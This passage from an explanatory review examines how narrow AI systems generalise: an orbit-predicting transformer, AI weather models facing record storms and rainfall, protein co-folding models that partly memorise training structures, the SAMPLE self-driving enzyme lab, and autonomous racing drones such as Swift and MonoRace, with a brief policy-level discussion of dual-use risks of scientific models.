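Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. Its previous position was (0.9801, −0.1987) and its current position is (1, 0), so its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as the next position, and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Earlier positions would only help to check for errors.

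Liu and colleagues then used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values can reproduce a given quantity. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Positions available to the network | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The contrast is one of degree, since 0.9 is still a fairly close match. A linear probe can show that a quantity is present inside a network, but not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the original study's fine-tuning tests, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian network would give sensible answers to new questions about force. They also relied on their knowledge of Newton's law to choose a limit of two positions and to decide which quantities to look for. The reply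 makes a good case that design choices affect which model a transformer learns, but a much weaker case that such a network could discover an unknown law.

It is also an unusually clear example of why accurate prediction does not establish a world model. The Keplerian network, which had not learned the mechanism, predicted orbits better than the Newtonian one, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points.

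The two kinds of network should make different predictions after something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a spacecraft pushes a small planet onto a new path and then leaves. A network that calculates the force needs two positions on the new path to continue correctly, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would be combining points from two ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn the mechanism will do better far from their training data, but they did not test this.

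Part of the disagreement is about the term "world model". Liu and colleagues object that many researchers apply it to any system that can simulate future states, which the Keplerian network does well. A world model should let a system work out new cases, so whether a network counts as having one depends on which new cases it is expected to handle. The Keplerian network can work out the path of an unfamiliar planet but may be unable to do so if something disturbs the planet's orbit. Similarly, MuZero's learned model was most accurate for familiar ways of playing.

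The chess results also fit this view. Unlike the Othello networks, the chess network receives the whole board as input, so it does not have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. Its legal moves on boards with extra queens are good evidence that it learned how the pieces move rather than memorising positions, but they are no evidence that it represents the aim of the game separately from the moves that usually achieve it.

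### A weather model that had never seen a strong hurricane

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an AI weather model, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the records do not contain one. FourCastNet takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere, predicts their values six hours later, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physics-based model.

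The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five versions of the training data and trained five networks on each, then tested them on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 5, the highest category:

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
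| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed worldwide | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Every storm tested there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Every storm tested there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

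Removing the strong storms worldwide took out a quarter of the training data. Networks that lost a random quarter did about as well as those with the full data, so the smaller quantity of data does not explain the failure. When the networks trained without strong storms started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

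The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. The three groups of networks in the first three rows had similar accuracy for global weather and for Category 1–2 storms, and the networks trained without strong storms predicted the paths of cyclones about as well as those trained on the full data. Ordinary matches had similarly failed to reveal KataGo's weakness.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures. These did not help, probably because the two types of storm work differently: heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, while storms further from the equator get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air. The training data therefore lacked the combination of pressure, wind and other conditions found in a strong tropical cyclone.

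Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean did help FourCastNet forecast them in another. It applied some of what it had learned across oceans, even though its inputs indirectly reveal location, for instance through the shape of the land, and it could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, networks trained without any strong storms from that region did about as well as those trained on the full data. The test is less demanding for the Atlantic, because the North Atlantic accounted for only about 9% of the samples removed in the worldwide version, compared with about 51% for the Western Pacific.

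The researchers also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a physical relationship called gradient-wind balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where g is gravity and ∂Z/∂r is how steeply the height of a surface of equal pressure rises with distance r from the centre. The right side combines the centrifugal effect of the wind speed V with the effect of the Earth's rotation, f × V. Above the lowest layer of air, real storms and those in ERA5 approximately satisfy this equation. FourCastNet's storms did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. Like the orbit network, FourCastNet made good forecasts without reproducing the physical relationship behind them.

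Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way. However, they retrained only FourCastNet, an early model that takes relatively little computing power to train, and tested only one kind of extreme. Such a model takes no action itself, but its failures matter because weather agencies use forecasts to issue warnings, and people evacuate based on those warnings. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the networks trained without strong storms forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one, and nothing in their output indicated the error.

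### Dubai's rainfall and the dispute over weather records

In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over an area of 100 by 100 km. The most rain for that area and duration in the training data of the leading AI weather models was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted less than 33 mm.

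The researchers argue that the models had learned from equally heavy or heavier rain in similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They call this translocation and distinguish it from the extrapolation that FourCastNet could not manage. To test their explanation, they fine-tuned GraphCast on data altered so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm then fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

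The experiment shows that rain in other places affects the forecast for Dubai. It is less conclusive about extrapolation, because the altered data removed examples of heavy rain and also trained GraphCast to predict, wrongly, no more than 30 mm from storms with the right conditions for heavy rain. Removing those storms from the data and retraining from scratch, as in the FourCastNet experiment, would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

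GraphCast underestimated very heavy rain even when it was within the range of its training data. For five storms that each brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This is partly because models like GraphCast tend to smooth out small-scale detail. FuXi's forecast for Dubai one day ahead reached 44 mm, so its much lower five-day forecast was probably due more to smoothing than to the lack of a local precedent.

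Smoothing is also central to a dispute about record-breaking weather in general. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES did better on the records, which Physics World reports included 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind in 2020 alone. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that AI models tend to stay within the extremes of their training data, "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

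Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance of 34 °C tomorrow and a 10% chance of 41 °C, the best forecast by this measure is 34.7 °C. Even a model with the correct probabilities would therefore not predict a record of 41 °C. HRES instead calculates one physically possible course of the weather, which will sometimes include the record.

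To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. The improvement in the second column refers to the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, three days ahead:

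| Ensemble | Improvement over the physics-based ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble missed many records because its forecasts were too similar to one another. A standard statistical correction removed most of that disadvantage, but the AI ensembles still gave more accurate probabilities than the corrected version. This is strong evidence that AI forecasts are not generally capped at local records, at least for heat in a single year.

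It is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. A temperature that breaks the record for one place in March may be ordinary in the same place in July, or a few hundred kilometres away in March. Models that can apply what they learned in one region to another should be able to forecast many such records without predicting weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

Recent results for tropical cyclones also leave open whether AI models can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the European Centre's ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, predicted the path, strength and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 with an average lead of a day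 or more over leading operational models. But its developers trained it on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as on general weather data, so its success is little evidence that it could forecast storms stronger than any on record. To test that, researchers would have to retrain such a model without the strongest storms, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

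## Protein models: from structure prediction to automated laboratories

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Experiments reveal these shapes slowly. After decades of work, they had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). The paper presents shapes predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold for almost all human proteins. AlphaFold is a common example of useful and safe narrow AI, and campaigners against general-purpose AI often cite it as the model to follow.

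### What AlphaFold 2 and 3 take in and predict

AlphaFold 2, introduced by Jumper, Evans and colleagues in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, lined up so that matching positions can be compared, and known structures of similar proteins where they exist. Related sequences help show which amino acids touch each other, because those that touch tend to change together during evolution. If a larger amino acid replaces one of them, for instance, a smaller one may replace its neighbour so that both still fit.

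One part of the network, the Evoformer, finds these patterns and uses them to estimate which amino acids are close together. A second part turns the estimates into a three-dimensional structure. The network can then refine this structure by feeding it back into itself, which is called recycling. It also gives a confidence score for each part of its prediction.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. Its exact training set is not public, but OpenFold, a copy with the same design and similar accuracy, was trained on more than 130,000 protein chains. AlphaFold 2 can predict the structures of difficult proteins that have no relatives in the archive. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) attribute this to evolutionary information from billions of sequences in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*.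 AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack such information. How well it generalises therefore depends partly on the data it looks up for each new protein.

AlphaFold 2 has also proved useful for tasks other than predicting the shape of a single protein, including finding where proteins bind to each other and identifying parts of floppy proteins that fold only under certain conditions (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*). Drug researchers have used its structures to search for ligands, small molecules that bind to a protein. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* that such searches found about as many ligands, of similar quality, as searches that used experimental structures. Researchers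 chose these new uses and supplied the extra software and laboratory tests.

AlphaFold 3 widened the task to predicting how proteins fit together with other proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and ligands (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from DeepMind, released it in May 2024. The model starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. Researchers call it a co-folding model because it predicts the protein and its partners together. Boltz, Chai-1 and Protenix have similar designs.

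### Proteins that have two folds

Most proteins have one main fold, but some switch between two very different ones. A model that had learned the physics of folding should predict both. Chakravarty and colleagues tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins, most of which had probably been in the training data in both forms. They also used two techniques that make AlphaFold 2 produce more varied structures by altering the evolutionary information it is given.

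Across more than 280,000 predictions, AlphaFold found both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins. AlphaFold 3 alone found both for 7. Missing evolutionary information explains only some of the failures, because a separate method had found signs of both folds in the related sequences of 56 proteins, and AlphaFold 2 missed one of the folds for 35 of them.

The confidence scores were also misleading. With the most successful technique, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known fold, but nearly 70% of the most confident predictions did.

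The researchers then tested AlphaFold on seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data. It reliably predicted both folds for only one. The sample is small, and five of the seven are relatives of one bacterial protein, RfaH. Another, BCCIPα, may not switch folds at all, though AlphaFold did not predict its known structure either.

Better evidence of memorisation comes from RfaH itself. One end of this protein forms a bundle of helices, then refolds into flat sheets when the protein becomes active. If researchers produce that end on its own, it forms sheets. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of that end, with no related sequences and no recycling, so it had to rely on what it learned in training. All 25 predictions were helices. The model had apparently associated the sequence with a structure from the archive, although that structure is correct only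 when the rest of the protein is present.

A cleaner test is to remove the second folds from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with strong hurricanes. Schafer and Porter (2024) did something similar in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*. They tested CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2's network trained on fewer structures, on eight fold-switching proteins and concluded that AlphaFold 2's success with such proteins depended on its training set.

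### Binding sites where the ligand should no longer fit

Another way to separate physics from memory is to change a protein so that its ligand should no longer bind. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, did this with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids in contact with ATP in three different ways and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the site:

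| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | ATP stays bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place ATP in the site |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All keep ATP in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the site | 0% | Two keep ATP fully in the site, two move it partly |
| Amino acids with very different size and polarity | 0% | All keep ATP in the site |

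The last two rows matter most. Masters and colleagues also present the glycine change as a failure, but ATP still binds 42% of the time in their own simulation, so predicting that it stays in place is not clearly wrong. In the other two cases, some predicted structures even had overlapping atoms.

CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the test with a protein and drug-like molecule that were not. Three of the four models again kept the molecule in nearly the same place. In a larger test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly where they were after each kind of change.

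The model's inputs partly explain this. Changing 11 amino acids leaves most of the sequence intact, so a search for related proteins will probably return the same ones as before. The model then receives strong evidence for the old binding site and only a few signs that the site is gone.

The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with an increasingly positive one, which the binding site should repel, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out. They also added small chemical groups to a sugar to weaken its binding. Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first addition, and they count this as the expected response. But in their simulation, the sugar was still bound 81% of the time after that addition, so Chai-1 probably moved it too soon.

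### Complexes unlike the training data

These failures may not matter in practice, because the altered proteins are artificial. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore assembled Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 high-quality structures of real protein-ligand complexes. All were released after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they tested.

A later release date does not make a structure new, because researchers often publish close relatives of structures they already have. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore scored each complex by its similarity to the closest one in the training data:

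similarity = share of the binding pocket in common × overlap of the ligands' shape and chemistry

If a complex shares 80% of its pocket with a training example and the ligands overlap by 50%, its similarity is 40%. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was on average within 2 ångströms of its true position and its distances to the protein were accurate. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.

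All four models, including AlphaFold 3, did worse as similarity to the training data fell. This helps explain the high scores on older tests. AlphaFold 3 places about 80% of ligands correctly on PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark, but 87% of the complexes in that benchmark are more than 50% similar to the training data.

A conventional physics-based program did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar complexes were not harder in themselves. The program was given the correct shape of the protein, which it would not have in practice. The researchers also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example. For familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they considered only the ligand's position, although they used the true structure to choose the example.

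Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than Boltz-1 but did not do noticeably better on unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-1x adds physical rules that steer the atoms as the model places them. Its structures were physically possible more often, but it did not place more ligands correctly.

Kim and colleagues got a more favourable result when they tested prediction methods on 489 of their own unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend on how chemically similar a ligand was to those in the training data.

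The two results are compatible. Up to 326 of the team's other Mac1 molecules were public before the models' training cutoff, so the binding site was familiar. The studies also differed in what they compared, with Kim and colleagues looking at the ligands' chemical structures and Škrinjar and colleagues at how ligands sit in their pockets. A chemically new molecule may still bind in a familiar way, and many of the Mac1 ligands make the same few contacts. The models seem able to fit new molecules into a known binding pattern, which is valuable in drug design because chemists often make hundreds of variants for one target.

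They did much worse when the protein had to change shape. A loop of Mac1 had swung open in 20 of the structures, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It predicted only 4 of 19 cases of a smaller twist, and wrongly predicted that twist in 8 structures that didn't have it.

A few samples from a model could miss shapes that it rarely produces. Boltz-2 would need about a million attempts, on average, to produce a one-in-a-million shape. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) presents a more efficient way to find such shapes. The method makes small changes to the random numbers behind a prediction and favours changes that lead to rare shapes. It then corrects for that preference, so if a shape appears 1,000 times too often, it divides the count by 1,000. Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable changes of shape, but it gave too much probability to shapes close to its training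 data. Hasyim concludes that it has learned some physics and also memorised structures, which fits the other tests better than either explanation alone.

### The 2026 models and who measured them

Several groups released new co-folding models in 2026. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, compared three with AlphaFold 3. They had not developed any of the four, although they were testing a method of their own for combining them. The table gives the percentage of correct or acceptable predictions:

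| Model | Proteins with ligands | Antibodies with their targets | Least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 28.9% |
| Protenix-v1 | 62.7% | 47.6% | 21.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 52.4% | 27.8% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 59.4% | – |

OpenDDE was better with antibodies and worse with ligands, and neither of the newer models in the last column beat AlphaFold 3. Combining all four models raised the best antibody result to 68.2%, but the best result on the least familiar complexes was still 28.9%. The models evidently have different strengths on antibodies, but combining them did not help with the ligands that all of them handle poorly.

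Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims a much larger advance for its own system, IsoDDE. It reports that the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses, and that it correctly predicted a ligand in a pocket that is hidden until the ligand binds. If these results hold, the earlier models' weakness is not a fixed limit of specialised AI.

Outside researchers cannot yet check this. The benchmark is public, but the company ran the test itself and has neither released the system nor explained how it works. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, called it "a major advance" but said that nobody outside the company knows the details. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that the company had sought access to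 drug companies' private structures. If IsoDDE was trained on such structures, its training data might include close matches to test complexes that are unlike anything in AlphaFold 3's training data. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team is making gains with public data.

### A laboratory that chooses its own experiments

AlphaFold only predicts protein structures. SAMPLE, described in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024), acts on its predictions by having robots make and test proteins. It searched for more heat-tolerant versions of a sugar-cutting enzyme among the 1,352 that could be made by combining 34 gene fragments the researchers had prepared.

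The statistical model is small compared with AlphaFold. It is a Gaussian process, which predicts the properties of an untested enzyme from those of tested enzymes with similar sequences, and is less certain when it has few similar ones to go on. For each enzyme it estimates the probability P that the enzyme works at all, the temperature T that it tolerates, and a margin of uncertainty U. The planner then calculates

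score = P × (T − lowest predicted T + U)

and selects the enzyme with the highest score. Suppose the lowest predicted temperature is 40 °C and there are three candidates:

| Enzyme | P | T | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 55 °C | 2 °C | 0.9 × (15 + 2) = 15.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 52 °C | 10 °C | 0.8 × (12 + 10) = 17.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 58 °C | 12 °C | 0.3 × (18 + 12) = 9.0 |

SAMPLE would test B first. A has a higher predicted temperature, but testing B could reveal more. C has the highest predicted temperature but probably doesn't work. If B does worse than predicted, the model lowers its predictions for enzymes that share B's fragments, and the next choice may be quite different.

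The uncertainty margin plays the same role as the bonus for rarely tried moves in AlphaGo Zero's search, but each test gives SAMPLE a physical measurement instead of another estimate from its own model. In about nine hours, the robots assemble the gene, produce the enzyme, heat samples to different temperatures and measure how much activity remains. Software checks at several stages whether the experiment has worked, and puts the enzyme back in the queue if it has not.

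Rapp and colleagues ran four copies of the program, each starting from the same six natural enzymes and testing three enzymes per round for 20 rounds. All four found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the starting enzymes did. One succeeded by round 7 and another only in round 17, because small measurement errors at the start had led them to try different enzymes. In two cases the checks missed a faulty result, which the researchers deliberately left in, and the programs recovered as they gathered more measurements. When people tested the four best enzymes by standard methods, all were clearly more heat-tolerant than the best natural one, two of them by nearly 10 °C.

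To see what the planner contributed, the researchers simulated 10,000 searches using existing data on another family of enzymes. Their rule needed about 26 measurements to find a heat-tolerant enzyme. Random choice needed three to four times as many, and so did a standard rule that ignores the chance that an enzyme will not work. Planning helped only when it accounted for that chance, because failed enzymes provide no data on heat tolerance.

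SAMPLE generalised only to new combinations of fragments that people had chosen. The best enzymes consisted entirely of natural fragments. The programs tried seven enzymes containing computer-designed fragments, and only two worked at all. Rapp and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other protein properties, but they say the greatest barrier is that each new property needs a test the robots can perform.

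People set the goal, supplied the materials and gave the program access to robots at a commercial laboratory that customers use remotely, but they did not approve individual experiments. The 20 rounds took almost six months, including a two-and-a-half-month pause caused by shipping delays, and about 9% of experiments failed. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* (2025) reserves its highest level of laboratory autonomy for systems that also maintain themselves and deal with safety hazards. SAMPLE would not qualify because people had to restock it, although Rapp and colleagues call it fully autonomous.

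Later work on designing proteins that bind to chosen targets uses the same cycle. The review *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* (2026) describes robots that assemble DNA, produce proteins and screen them, though some of the final measurements are only partly automated. According to the review, researchers need automation to complete a cycle in days or weeks instead of a month.

### Harmful uses of narrow scientific models

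A model confined to one scientific task can still be dangerous, because the same knowledge may be useful for both good and bad purposes. Urbina and colleagues warned in a 2022 commentary on their own drug-discovery model that people could also use such a model to design toxic substances. Such a model can be dangerous without general intelligence or freedom to act, since a person can supply the harmful goal and carry out the remaining work.

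A common reply is that a computer design harms nobody until someone makes the substance and shows that it works, which are two separate barriers. The evidence from protein models supports this. Their predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar molecules, so new designs need testing, and SAMPLE's delays show that even an ordinary enzyme can take months of work in a well-equipped laboratory. But automated laboratories are meant to make this work faster and cheaper. Rapp and colleagues put the cost of a 20-round search at $5,200 and estimated that it would take two months with better planning. Because the barriers depend on laboratory technology and who may use it, we can learn little from them about the safety of the model itself.

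Anyone can obtain an open model such as Boltz-2, so outside scientists can find its weaknesses, but its developers have little control over how people use it. Isomorphic Labs can decide who uses IsoDDE, but this restriction means that nobody else can verify what it can do. Remote laboratories provide another point of control, since their operators can check who is ordering an experiment and refuse to run it, whichever model proposed it.

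## Racing drones: vision, control and unseen tracks

A racing drone has to sense, decide and act hundreds of times a second, whereas SAMPLE took hours over each experiment. In drone racing, small aircraft with four propellers fly through square gates in a fixed order, at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. Human pilots steer remotely, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. An autonomous drone has to work out its own position and control its own motors.

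Swift was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report that it won 15 of 25 races against three champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Swift combined a stereo camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, with a network that detected gates. A small control network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then flew the drone.

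Before the races, the researchers flew Swift on the same track while a motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room, measured its exact position. They used the recordings to add realistic errors to the simulator and trained the control network further. Swift raced without motion capture, but its developers had fitted it to one track in one room. Human pilots cope when a track looks different from before, for instance under different lighting, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail.

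### From a camera image to motor commands

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 took away some of this help. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera and an inertial sensor. They banned external position data at every stage, including preparation, and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The winning system, which Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues describe in *MonoRace* (2026), came from Delft University of Technology. It turns camera images into motor commands in five steps:

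1. A neural network, GateNet, marks which pixels of the image belong to a gate (gate segmentation).
2. Another program fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and takes the points where they cross as the gate's corners. It can therefore find a corner even if the marked area is rounded there.
3. The software knows the size of the gates and has a map of the track, so it can calculate where the camera must be for the corners to appear where they do.
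4. A Kalman filter combines this position with the readings from the inertial sensor.
5. A control network takes the resulting estimate, along with the positions of the next gates, and sets the power of the four motors.

Between images, the Kalman filter predicts the drone's position from its acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these predictions add up, and each usable image corrects them:

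new estimate = prediction + K × (camera position − prediction)

K is close to 1 when the camera position is much more reliable than the prediction, and close to 0 when it is much less reliable. If the filter predicts that the drone is 10.0 m along the track, the camera gives 10.4 m and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 10.1 m. MonoRace judges the reliability of the camera position from how well it can see the gates:

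error variance = 0.02 × d² / (c² × g)

Here d is the distance to the gate in metres, c the number of corners found and g the number of gates. Four corners of a single gate 4 m away give a variance of 0.02, or a typical error of 14 cm. At 8 m the error doubles to 28 cm. With eight corners at 4 m, it falls to 7 cm.

The control network has three layers of 64 neurons and about 10,000 weights, compared with 109 million parameters in the network that predicted planetary orbits. It runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller, a small chip. It has no planner and turns each situation directly into motor commands. Bahnam and colleagues expect such networks to bring near-optimal control to very small and cheap robots, and acknowledge that flight this fast has obvious military uses.

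Much of the engineering dealt with bad sensor data. In hard turns, vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, the false readings made the filter's estimates wrong, and the drone crashed. The team made the filter compare the readings with a physical model of the drone and use the model's values when the two differed too much. With one of its faster controllers, the drone finished two of four flights without this correction and all three flights with it. Electrical interference also corrupted some of the camera images. The drone completed a full run with half its images corrupted. In a flight with 75% corrupted, it finished one lap, then flew more than 25 m without a valid image and hit a gate.

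Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), in *On Your Own*, measured how much speed a drone loses by relying on its own sensors. Unlike MonoRace, their drone follows a path computed in advance, and a planner keeps recalculating its next moves as it flies. On a track with motion capture, it averaged 4.44 seconds per lap with the external measurements. With only its own sensors it averaged 4.65 seconds, about 5% slower, though over just six laps. A world-champion pilot averaged 4.71 seconds. On another track, without motion capture, the pilot was slightly faster, averaging 5.80 seconds to the drone's 6.02.

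The team later took this drone to two more venues with new tracks. For these, they fine-tuned the gate detector on 80 additional images, adjusted the camera settings and computed new paths. This was modest work, but the system did not adapt to the new venues on its own.

### Practising on a different drone each time

A control network needs far more practice flights than a real drone would survive, so developers train it in simulation. But no simulator matches a real drone exactly, because batteries run down, propellers differ slightly, and airflow is complicated at high speed. A network trained with a single set of physical values may rely on details that are wrong for the real drone.

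Domain randomisation addresses this by changing the simulated drone for every practice flight. MonoRace's simulator has 30 parameters for properties such as drag, thrust and motor response. For example, a motor nominally takes 25 milliseconds to close about 63% of the gap between its current and commanded speeds. If the developers randomise this time by 50%, each practice flight uses a value between 12.5 and 37.5 milliseconds. The network has to fly well across the whole range, so it cannot depend on one exact value.

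The developers also varied the images by pasting gates onto photographs of places such as warehouses and car parks, changing the colours and lighting, and adding blur and noise. GateNet trained on 3,500 of these artificial images for every 500 real ones.

Randomisation widens the training distribution so that it may include the real drone. A successful first flight on real hardware is zero-shot transfer, but it need not involve extrapolation. During MonoRace's fastest run, the measured forces mostly stayed within 30% of the simulator's standard values, and the drone remained stable when they went outside that range.

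Making the controllers more robust also made them slower. The team trained several and named each after its fastest run in whole seconds. M23 trained with most parameters randomised by 50% and succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights. M17 succeeded in only 5 of 7. M16, the fastest, trained with some important parameters randomised by just 15 to 20%. The controllers also differed in their rewards and in the safety margin they kept around gates, so randomisation explains only part of the difference.

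In simulation, all the controllers completed about 90% of their test flights, even with every parameter randomised by 30%. The simulator predicted real flight times well but crashes less well, because it leaves out the vision system's errors.

*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which a real drone fell outside the range randomised in training. The system, from the same laboratory, converts the marked gate pixels and a few motion readings directly into motor commands, using a learned world model that also estimates the drone's physical properties during flight. In training, the maximum motor speed varied between 2,480 and 3,720 radians per second. When a failing battery reduced it to 2,200 in a real flight, the drone adjusted its path and completed all five laps. This was a fairly mild test, since the speed was only about 11% below the range. Another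 drone, whose camera was mounted at an angle outside the training range, crashed. Verraest and colleagues think the angle was the likely cause, though a single crash cannot establish that.

### The Abu Dhabi race

The competition track had 11 gates with openings 1.5 m wide, and a run consisted of two laps. M17 won the time trial between the AI teams. MonoRace then faced three human world champions in a knockout tournament, with these official results:

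| Round | Controller | MonoRace | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | M17 | 17.18 s | No time |
| Semi-final | M16 | 16.59 s | No time |
| Final | M16 | No time | No time |

MonoRace's fastest run was its semi-final, at 16.56 seconds by the team's own timing. Its human opponents in the semi-final and final had best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds in their other heats, so the drone was faster than both when it completed the course.

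MonoRace won the final even though neither side recorded a time. Bahnam and colleagues do not explain how the organisers chose the winner. In Swift's races, if both drones crashed, the one that had flown further won, and Abu Dhabi may have had a similar rule. The final is therefore weaker evidence than the semi-final that the drone could outfly a champion.

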